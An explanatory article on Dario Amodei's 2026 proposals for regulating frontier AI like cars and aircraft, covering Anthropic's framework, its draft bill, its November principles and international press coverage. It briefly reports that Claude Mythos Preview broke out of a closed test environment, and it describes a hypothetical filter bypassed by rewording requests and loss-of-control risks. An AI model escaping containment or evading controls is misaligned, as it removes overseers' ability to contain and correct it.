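# Dario Amodei's call for AI rules modelled on car and aviation regulation

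## What Amodei told the Financial Times in April 2026

In April 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that society "should be thinking about regulating AI the way you regulate cars and aeroplanes". He said everyone understands that cars and aircraft have great economic value and that manufacturers must build them with care: "If they aren't built right, they can kill you." *Right problem, wrong solution* (Browne, 2026), an article in the Australian magazine *Inside Story*, quotes the remark in English and reports that John Thornhill, the *Financial Times*'s innovation editor, interviewed Amodei over lunch at an Italian restaurant in San Francisco. The interview was out by 17 April, the date of an Italian report linked from *Dario Amodei Anthropic* (2026), a page on the news aggregator Zazoom.

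Amodei also discussed subjects other than regulation, including the duties of the very rich and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* drew him to AI. He repeated his forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, he said that AI can only "diffuse at the speed of trust" and that trust is scarce. The comparison with cars and aircraft took up only a few sentences, in which he spoke tentatively of thinking about that kind of regulation and did not propose a law.

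### Amodei, Anthropic and frontier models

Big Technology's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei was born in San Francisco in 1983 to a Jewish mother and an Italian father, and that in his youth he cared about little besides mathematics and physics. He was a senior research scientist at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, and later vice president of research at OpenAI. According to his hosts at a Council on Foreign Relations talk, he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 there, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The Irish Times (2026) reports that he left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic after clashing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's direction and safeguards. By January 2026 Anthropic was negotiating an investment that would value it at $350 billion.

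Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. The most capable Claude models are frontier models, the strongest general-purpose models of their time, which cost a great deal to train and which only a few companies can build. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on the tasks its developer sets. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet. Some other developers publish theirs, and they can't recall these open-weight models because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it and alter it.

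A common way to regulate frontier models without burdening every small software firm is to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations at a cost of over $100 million. A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins. But it is a crude guide to danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do.

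The companies' own safety policies are mostly based on what their models can do instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic. The policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and commit the company to checking whether its models are approaching them. Each company wrote its own policy. Amodei's remark bears on whether such checks should become compulsory and who should set their terms.

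### What he asked for, and what he left open

Lapshin and Kotova give the fullest account of his answer in their summary of the interview for the business outlet Oninvest. Their article is a machine translation from Russian, so it is more reliable on the substance of what he said than on his wording. In their account, Amodei wanted mandatory assessment of AI models, which he presented as the next step in strengthening cybersecurity. An outside organisation, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could set the standards. These would resemble the standards people expect of a car, such as having brakes, airbags and seat belts.

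The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that works on safety practices and is funded by leading AI companies. Anthropic founded it in 2023 with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is separate from any single developer but closely tied to the industry, which makes it an odd example for anyone worried about companies assessing their own work. Its publications also differ from those of a standards authority. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), for instance, is a short paper, drawn from discussions among member firms and biosafety experts, about when a model's grasp of biology should trigger extra safeguards. It acknowledges that setting such thresholds and testing models against them can be hard.

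That concession matters for the seat-belt comparison because there is much less agreement about which safeguards AI models should have, or how an inspector would tell whether one works. Engineers agreed long ago that cars should have seat belts, and an inspector can see whether they are there. Amodei's example illustrates the kind of basic check that buyers would take for granted, but it doesn't specify which safeguards to require for AI.

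He was also vague about how the rules would work. One body could write the standards and another could test products against them, but neither could make a company comply unless the law gave it that power. Mandatory assessment would need a government's backing, and Browne notes that Amodei has repeatedly called on the US government to regulate the industry. But neither Browne nor Lapshin and Kotova report him saying which agency would enforce the standards or what would happen to a model that failed. A regulator might block the model's release, allow it on conditions, or merely publish the result, and these would burden a company very differently. It is also unclear whether he meant every chatbot, only models above some compute threshold, or only those with dangerous abilities.

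The comparison does not fill these gaps, because Amodei mentioned cars and aircraft together, and the two are regulated differently. In the United States, the aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design before the maker can sell it, while carmakers certify their own vehicles. In June 2026, Amodei published a much more specific proposal that would give independent auditors what amounts to a veto, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

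### Claude Mythos Preview

The interview took place about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit). Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Lapshin and Kotova add that some had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Browne writes that the model could link small flaws together into a route for a major attack, and that it broke out of a closed test environment when its designers challenged it to. The worry was that someone with the same tool could shut down banks, power supplies or communications.

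Anthropic therefore held the model back from general release. It gave access through Project Glasswing to about forty large companies, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers learned of them. This could give them only a head start, as Amodei suspected that open-source models and Chinese developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months. Users also soon got around the restriction on Mythos, reportedly by guessing where the model was located, according to a 23 April headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page.

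This is the strongest reason Amodei had for asking for rules at that time. Anthropic could withhold its model, but its decision bound nobody else, and the next company to build something similar might sell it. A legal duty to test models before release would cover careless developers as well as careful ones. But his own estimate also implies limits to such a duty. An American law would not bind a developer in China, and testing before release cannot bring back weights that someone has already published.

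Mythos is also an awkward fit for his comparison. Cars that "aren't built right" kill people because something in them fails, whereas Mythos was dangerous because people could have used a working model to do harm. There is no obvious equivalent of a brake test for that danger. An assessor would have to judge what people might do with the model and how far the company's restrictions would stop them.

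Governments took notice of Mythos. The European Central Bank began asking banks about their digital defences, and Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said the model was discussed at length at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Washington. On 17 April the Associated Press reported, in a story Fortune carried, that the White House chief of staff would meet Amodei to discuss it. This was a change of mood in an administration that, according to Browne, had opposed any constraint on the industry.

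Alastair MacGibbon, formerly Australia's e-safety commissioner, met Anthropic's representatives in Sydney that month and said afterwards that they were "right about the problem, but wrong about the solution". He objected to Anthropic deciding who received the tool, because every organisation it left out stayed exposed. He wanted wider and earlier access to the defensive tools, which a test before release would not provide. His objection could still be taken to support Amodei, because it is an argument against letting a private company make such decisions alone.

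Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. (The prospectus came out on 26 October 2026, and its risk factors included the end of humanity and Amodei's own reputation, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page that day.) Thornhill noted that Amodei's tone grated with critics in Silicon Valley, who observed how well his principles matched his company's commercial interests. One critic accused him of using disaster as a marketing tool. The suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that a product is too powerful to release also advertises the product, and a company with a large safety staff will find compulsory testing easier to bear than a small rival will. But Amodei had been making versions of this call for years, which a commercial explanation has to account for.

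### His position before April 2026

Anthropic first responded to the problem with a rule for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels and requires stricter precautions as their abilities grow. Anthropic can change the policy because it is voluntary, and has revised it several times.

Anthropic was hesitant about binding rules when California's legislature took up SB 1047 in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the company backed the bill, but this describes only its final position. In July, it had offered support only if legislators amended the text, and had objected in particular to letting the state act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill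 in September. The July objection is in tension with Amodei's later comparison to aviation, where regulators approve aircraft designs to prevent crashes before any occur.

This may be partly because he thought the danger was further away. At a conference in November 2024, Amodei said that current models were "not smart enough" and "not autonomous enough" to pose much serious risk, but warned that this was changing quickly. His modest support for rules still set him apart from investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had called AI regulation "the foundation of a new totalitarianism".

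In 2025 Amodei settled on disclosure requirements. In June he wrote an article opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic later supported SB 53, a California law that makes frontier developers publish how they manage risk. In November he said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025). Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." That same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, that is, of trying to shape the rules to shut out its competitors.

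Amodei went further in January 2026, in a 20,000-word essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that political interest in AI risk rose and fell with fashion, although the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In the essay's central argument, which Glenn Lockwood reproduces in his notes, Amodei says companies will do some work on steering models reliably without being told to, because it has some commercial value. But as competition intensifies, they will give less attention to the danger of models acting on their own. He concluded that "the only solution is legislation", meaning laws that directly affect how AI companies behave or that reward research on these problems. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its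 warnings.

In June Amodei explained the change by saying that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls for chips and collecting data about AI's effects on work. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote. He named Mythos Preview as perhaps the clearest sign that the evidence had since become undeniable. The timing fits a change in what was politically possible better than a change in his own views, because he had called legislation the only solution more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Lapshin and Kotova likewise say that the model only strengthened a conviction he already held.

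## The rules he later proposed

On 10 June 2026, about two months after the interview, Amodei made a detailed proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on his website. He wrote that AI should be regulated by a body like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft and can ground them. Frontier models, he argued, should go through technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and a model that falls short of high safety standards should not reach the public or stay on the market. Anthropic released a nineteen-page legislative plan the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

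### From disclosure to binding rules

Amodei started by granting much of the case against regulation. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, a point he credited to the economist Friedrich Hayek, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thought both problems applied to AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic could see that models might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or misbehave on their own, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks.

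His evidence was Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei wrote that if the company gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, and the list could miss some of the biggest risks. He said Anthropic had run into this several times. The 95% looks like an illustration rather than a measurement, since he doesn't explain how anyone counted the effort or which requirements proved pointless. The admission is still telling, because Anthropic wrote the list itself and knew its models better than any legislature could. It could also correct the list afterwards. Statutes are much harder to correct, which was one reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047.

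As an interim measure, Amodei favoured laws requiring AI developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could then wait for evidence and write narrow rules for the dangers that proved real. Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought legislators had waited long enough, because "now the risks are clearly here". Congress can take several years to act, and he expected AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if progress continued at the same rate for another year or two.

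Someone who opposed SB 1047 because nobody yet knew what to regulate could accept every step of this argument and favour binding rules in 2026. But the argument depends on how much of the danger has come into view. Mythos Preview had shown what a frontier model could do in cybersecurity. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own might not be far behind. So by his own standard the evidence was strongest for cybersecurity, and he was asking for rules on the other risks somewhat ahead of the evidence. Anthropic (2026) defends doing so in its legislative plan, the *Advanced AI Framework*, on the grounds that waiting for a perfect policy means having no policy during a critical period, when the most severe risks are in view but have not yet happened.

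Amodei added drugs to cars and aircraft in this version of the comparison, although later in the essay he complains that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. He attributes this partly to regulators' assumption that most candidates will fail, and he asks for quicker routes for treatments developed with AI. The two positions are consistent, because he wants strict rules for AI itself and faster approval for the things people make with it. But an AI regulator that took seven years to review a model would be useless, and the essay does not explain how an agency modelled on existing regulators would avoid such delays.

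### The five elements

The proposal in the essay has five elements, and they settle a good deal that Amodei had left open in April.

- **Testing.** A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for its level of risk in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. The last is on the list because a model that can do research by itself could make the other three dangers arrive sooner.
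- **Power to block.** The government could block or deter a model's release if the third party's assessment led it to conclude that the risk was unacceptable. This power would cover the four areas only, so an official could not use it against a chatbot for its political opinions or for its effect on jobs.
- **A choice of tester.** A government agency could do the evaluations, as the FAA does for aircraft. Or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations, which would test models against set standards. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach. He did not choose between them.
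- **Security.** Developers would have to protect their model weights, regularly hire or assign people to try to break in, and work with the government against major attackers.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

The security element matters more than its place on the list suggests. A model may pass its tests because the company has put filters around it that refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those filters.

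### What the Advanced AI Framework would require

Anthropic's framework turns these elements into duties with specific figures. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial condition exempts universities, start-ups and other small developers, however powerful their models are. It is set higher than the revenue cut-off on the order of $100 million that Anthropic mentioned in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, an earlier proposal limited to disclosure. A higher threshold makes some sense for heavier duties, but a small company with a dangerous model would face none of them. Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that the computation needed to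 train a dangerous model may fall over time. It suggests that the government review the criteria at least once a year and perhaps add a threshold based on what models can do.

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework that explains how it evaluates the four risks and names the executive responsible, and would certify every year that it had followed the framework. It would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, behaviour and test results, whenever it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it offered to customers and any substantially riskier ones that only its staff used.

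These duties fit Amodei's worry about rigid lists. The law would specify what a company must examine and disclose, but let the company decide how to run the tests and which safeguards to use. An outsider would then judge whether the company had done this well. Within six months of the law's enactment, every covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and question staff. It would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions about risk. The company could keep its trade secrets and security details confidential, but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

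Anthropic concedes that a mature profession of AI evaluators does not exist yet. It also expects some companies to go "evaluator shopping", looking for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Public money or a common industry fund could pay for the work, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer for its income.

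Every version of the plan includes penalties. The agency could seek fines from a company that failed to carry out a required evaluation, publish a safety framework or report an incident. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue, but the plan doesn't specify a percentage. The plan would also prohibit lying about compliance and retaliating against employees who report problems.

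Anthropic is less definite about stopping a model. It offers a set of options, which legislators can "mix and match", and says they could begin with a lighter version. In the approach it describes, the agency could act on four grounds:

1. The company has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
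4. The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards active.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict the use of a model already released.

Much of this part of the framework restrains the agency. One option is to make it go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. A temporary order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would let the agency act only on the four grounds, and not on its own opinion of a model's risk. Anthropic also proposes that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards and that companies have a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. These are the guards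 against political favouritism that Amodei called for in the essay. Without such limits, an official could call a model dangerous to punish a company that had displeased the government.

Anthropic soon had its own dispute with the executive branch. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), on 12 June the US Department of Commerce required the company to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The proposed framework was already public, so its safeguards were not a response to the order.

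The second part of the framework aims to make society harder to damage. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The bodies that handle reports of software flaws would get enough money to deal with 10 to 100 times the present volume, in under a week. This part covers a weakness in the first, since better DNA screening would help even if a would-be attacker had used a model from abroad or from a company below the thresholds.

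### One model from training to a failed test

Suppose Congress enacts the framework, and an imaginary company called Larkspur earns $600 million a year from AI, spends $800 million on research, and is planning a model that will take 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The rules apply because the model is over the compute threshold and Larkspur's revenue is over $500 million. If Larkspur earned $450 million instead, it would meet neither financial criterion and could release the same model with no duties under the framework.

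Larkspur publishes its safety framework, names a responsible executive and sets up a security programme. It has until 1 July to engage an evaluator. The company finishes training its model in August, and its staff test the model in all four risk areas. With its safeguards switched off, the model gives useful help with several steps towards a biological weapon. Larkspur adds a filter that refuses such requests, concludes that the remaining risk is low, and releases the model on 1 October with a system card.

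Anthropic's framework requires the system card at release and the evaluator's involvement "regularly", but it does not require a company to hold a model back until the evaluator or the agency has approved it. An aircraft maker, by contrast, cannot sell a new design until the FAA has certified it. The framework avoids long queues this way, but its check is weaker than the essay's language about blocking releases suggests.

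Larkspur published its last risk report on 1 September, so the next is due by 1 March. Suppose the evaluator works to the same timetable. It reads the unredacted report, tries the filter and finds that rewording a request gets past it. It publishes a review concluding that the model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By then the public has been using the model for five months.

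Even after this failure, the model stays on the market until Larkspur withdraws it or is ordered to. But the agency now has grounds to act. If Congress chose the court option, the agency sues for a fine and a ban on further releases until Larkspur repairs the filter. If the danger is extreme, it also asks for limits on access to the current model, and if catastrophe is imminent, it can get a temporary order first. Larkspur can ask for an expedited hearing. It might argue that the agency has broken the framework's rule on consistent treatment by taking no action against a competitor that sells an equally capable model with the same weak filter.

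If the evaluator had found the flaw in September, before the release, the agency's position would have been less clear. Its fourth ground refers to models "as deployed", which describes a model in use better than one awaiting release, and the ban on "further" models would apply more clearly to Larkspur's next product than to this one. Legislators who wanted rules like those for aircraft would have to add a duty to wait before release.

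The following spring, on 10 April, Larkspur discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. Under the framework this is a critical safety incident, and the company must report it within 15 days, by 25 April. If it misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and a larger one if it has broken the rules before.

### The October draft bill

Federal officials wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and Anthropic gave a draft to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement.

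The draft settled several questions that the framework had left open, mostly by narrowing the government's power. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Requiring imminence was a large change from the June framework, under which the agency could act on a significant risk and needed imminence only to get a temporary order or a faster lawsuit.

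Even then the Commerce Department could not block a model itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. A damning review of Larkspur's model gave the agency grounds to act in the June version, but here the department would still have had to make its own case in court.

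The draft also weakened the checks on evaluators. In June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private testers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their work, and could take payment from the companies they assessed as long as it did not depend on the results. But they could certify their own qualifications, according to Hashim, and the department could never set standards for them.

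The draft also differed from the framework on state law. In the framework, Anthropic had opposed any federal override of state AI laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have overridden the state laws on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. After protests from safety advocates, Cimino said this part was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

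### The five principles of November 2026

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, Amodei (2026) offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He had already argued in September that the industry should slow down, and Cimino had explained in October that those ideas were too new for the draft bill.

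Several of the principles would apply the rules earlier in a model's development. Under the June framework, models would be scrutinised mainly at release and in six-monthly reports. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei now wanted a company to complete a risk assessment every time it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. This is a substantial extension because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, for example if it escapes its developer's control or an intruder steals it. The June framework had asked companies to report on risky internal models, but its remedies dealt mainly with deployed ones.

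Amodei also restored some of what the October draft had removed. Testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations they license would carry it out. The standard for blocking was an unacceptable risk to the public, with no mention of imminence in the passages Stanton quotes. He still wanted a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But besides biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, his list of dangers now included "other key national security risks", which would give an official more room for interpretation than the closed list of June.

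The June framework gave evaluators documents, models and answers to reasonable questions. Amodei now wanted every frontier company to give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. The idea comes from his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that a team from an organisation such as METR work inside each company, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cited bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In Larkspur's case, such a team could have tested the filter while the company was still building it, months before the published review.

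The last two principles are a bigger departure, because they would restrict companies even when each model passed its tests. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable without human involvement. Amodei suggested a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. He did not propose to stop developers from using AI to speed up their research, as they already do. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. If Larkspur did the same and finished training a model on 1 August, it could not use the model to work on a successor until 15 August. The value of the delay depends on how much its staff and evaluators can learn about the model in two weeks. Someone would also have to decide when a model counts as significantly more capable.

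Amodei wants legislation to moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry. Such a law would need a measure of capability and a permitted rate of increase, and the June framework contains neither. Anthropic itself postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the security of its weights and its work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

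Aviation offers no real precedent for these two principles. The FAA decides whether an aircraft design is safe, but does not limit how much it may improve on the last one. In June, Amodei had treated automated research as one more ability for evaluators to test. By November he wanted to restrict its use directly, which involves judging the speed of the whole field rather than a particular product.

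He argued against leaving safety to the companies. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he said that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public, however carefully Anthropic and most of its competitors behaved. This is his best argument for compulsion, and it applies especially to pacing, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a faster one. He answered fears that China would catch up by saying that the United States could combine domestic rules with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. It would also cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights better, and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. On this argument, how safe it is to slow down at home depends on how well those controls work.

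## How the European and Latin American press reported the call

Two Italian outlets put Amodei's brief comparison with cars and aircraft in their headlines. On 17 April Prima Online, which covers the media business, ran "Ai, Amodei al Ft: servono regole come per auto e aerei" (AI needs rules like those for cars and planes). The online newspaper Open ran almost the same headline the next day, with a second line about his warnings on jobs and cybersecurity. Zazoom reproduces the opening of both stories.

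Prima began its story by quoting Amodei, in Italian, as saying, "I think we should regulate artificial intelligence as we regulate cars and planes." In English, he had said that society "should be thinking about regulating AI" in this way, so the translation turned a suggestion to consider such regulation into a call for it.

The Russian summary by Lapshin and Kotova kept Amodei's hesitation in the line "we should look at regulating AI", but it made errors elsewhere. Amodei's "big blob of compute", his name for the mass of computing power behind AI, became the "Big Computing Coma", probably because one form of the Russian word for a lump has the same spelling as the word for a coma. The translation also misdated America's Gilded Age to the 1970s and 1980s.

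Open gave its readers more context. It wrote that Amodei was "again" calling for stricter rules, which is accurate, since he had been asking for legislation since at least January. "Stricter" is a slightly odd word for what he wanted, because readers in the European Union, which already had an AI Act, could take it to mean adding to existing law. Amodei was mainly addressing the United States, where Congress had passed nothing comparable. Open then moved quickly to his view that AI progress was not slowing and to the fears this progress caused, starting with jobs. It reported that up to half of entry-level white-collar positions could go "already in the next few years". Amodei had said five years, so Open's wording was vaguer and made the losses sound closer.

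The German site The Decoder took a different story from the same interview. Its headline was about AI scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more computation, and the article led with Amodei's remark that "there's no end to the rainbow". The rest of the short article dealt with jobs and public trust. Amodei conceded that the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it promised, and asked whether people would take those promises for "propaganda" or "vaporware". The article did not mention cars, aircraft, Mythos or regulation, whereas Prima's headline could have given the impression that rules were his main subject.

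These news items were based on another newspaper's interview and contained little independent reporting. The Decoder quoted only Amodei. Lapshin and Kotova repeated some doubts from the *Financial Times*, which had mentioned critics in Silicon Valley and analysts who thought Mythos gave Anthropic the capabilities of a state. Neither article included a response from a regulator, a rival company or an expert on car or aircraft rules.

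Brief searches in Spanish and Portuguese found no Latin American report of the interview, though newspapers there that reprint *Financial Times* articles may have carried it.

### An Italian story

Open described Amodei as a manager "of Italian origins". Neither The Decoder nor Lapshin and Kotova mentioned his ancestry, but it helps to explain why a remark to a British newspaper made headlines in Italy. The Italian press was already following the family. When *Time* magazine named Amodei and his sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder, among the most influential people of 2026, the Italian edition of *Elle* wrote about the Italian presence on the list. Zazoom's list of most discussed topics included a headline about why the pair deserved the Italian state's highest honour.

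Mythos was the other reason for interest. The same list included one headline about why Anthropic did not want people to use its new model and another about an AI so powerful that it was frightening. Open also introduced the interview as coming after the launch of Mythos. Italian readers therefore learned the immediate reason for Amodei's concern, which The Decoder did not give its readers.

### Coverage of the June proposal

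Die Zeit's *Anthropic-Chef* (2026) appeared early on 11 June, the morning after Amodei published his essay, under a headline saying that the government should be able to stop risky AI. The headline focused on the power to block a model, which Amodei had not mentioned in his April remarks. It left out the comparison with cars and aircraft, so German readers could understand it without knowing what the FAA is.

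The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid said in its report on Anthropic's legislative framework that the company wanted compulsory rules rather than recommendations developers could ignore. The site added that OpenAI had already taken a similar position, and that Anthropic had a second document, the Economic Policy Framework, about what happens to work when AI takes over tasks people used to do.

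TecnoAndroid reported that Amodei thought a *valutazione vincolante*, a binding assessment, should become normal. The phrase can mean an assessment that a company must undergo, or one whose result it must obey. Anthropic's framework clearly required companies to undergo assessment, but largely left it to legislators to decide whether they must obey the result. A reader who took "binding" in the stronger sense would have thought the plan was closer to aircraft certification than it was.

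### Coverage of the September essay

In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and the press also covered his competitors' reactions. The Italian online newspaper Il Post published *Ora i capi delle aziende di AI vogliono rallentare* ("Now the heads of AI companies want to slow down") on 12 September 2026. It reported that Amodei wanted to avoid losing control of AI systems and that others had followed him. On Developpez.com, a French site for software developers, *Dario Amodei, PDG d'Anthropic, souhaite freiner le développement de l'IA* named two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI.

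The journal Le Grand Continent published the complete essay in French on 12 September (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*) and in Spanish a day later (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*), which let readers judge the argument for themselves. The journal estimated that the French version would take 31 minutes to read. A summary of a few hundred words has little room for conditions and exceptions, which make up much of the difference between one proposal for regulation and another.

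The two titles differ slightly in meaning. The French *ralentir* means to slow down. The Spanish *frenar* means to brake and can also mean to halt, so someone who read only the Spanish headline might have thought Amodei wanted development to stop. CNN Chile's *CEO de Anthropic pide supervisión estatal de la IA* avoided this misunderstanding by stating that he rejected a total ban. It reported that he asked for more regulation, independent evaluations and supervision by democratic governments, and its headline mentioned supervision rather than the slowdown.

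Puel asked in his introduction whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. Amodei was changing his position on the speed of AI development, since his June proposal had set no limit on it. Rules for cars and aircraft don't limit the speed of development either, which may be why the comparison was missing from the September headlines.

Reports also differed over what Amodei had said about his own industry:

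- Folk (2026), in *L’industria dell’AI ha mentito sui rischi*, had him saying that the industry lied about the risks. The headline, in Forbes Italia, called this a mea culpa.
- Mannelli (2026), in *IA, Amodei accusa l'industria*, wrote for the Italian online newspaper Affaritaliani that he accused much of the industry of hiding the risks.
- CNN Chile wrote that, according to Amodei, the industry had played the risks down for years.

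Saying that companies lied about or hid a risk implies that they knew better, but a company can play down a risk out of optimism. "Lied" is probably closest to Amodei's own word, because another Affaritaliani headline, linked from Mannelli's article, quoted him as saying that the industry had lied to people for too long. Calling his statement a mea culpa also counts Anthropic among the guilty, while calling it an accusation against "the industry" leaves open that he was exempting his own company.

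### Clark's racing car

In October, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that letting AI companies carry on without strict laws was like letting a racing car loose on the streets at night without brakes. *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP that the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published on 16 October, covered his appearance in Bangkok at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Clark also said it struck him that the toys he bought for his children were more heavily regulated than the "literal superintelligence" he worked with.

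Amodei had used cars as an example of a dangerous product that society already regulates well. Clark's comparison to an unregulated car covers more of the problem. A racing car does not belong on a public street at night even if it has good brakes, and a model like Mythos was similarly dangerous although it worked as intended. Rules about how a manufacturer builds the car would not be enough, because someone would also have to decide who may drive it and where.

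Clark's call for strict laws came on the same day that Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, which was weaker than the company's June framework. Folha de S.Paulo put both the racing car and the toys at the top of its story. They were vivid arguments for having laws, but readers could not learn from them how strict Anthropic wanted those laws to be.

### Coverage of the November principles

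Sky TG24's *Anthropic, ecco le cinque regole per un'IA più sicura secondo Amodei* (2026) covered the essay of 30 November the following day. The Italian news channel used the phrase "five rules" in its headline, but in the introduction it correctly called them principles that could become the basis of legislation. Several of them did not yet specify what a company must do. For instance, Amodei proposed moderating the pace of the whole industry but did not say what pace would be allowed.

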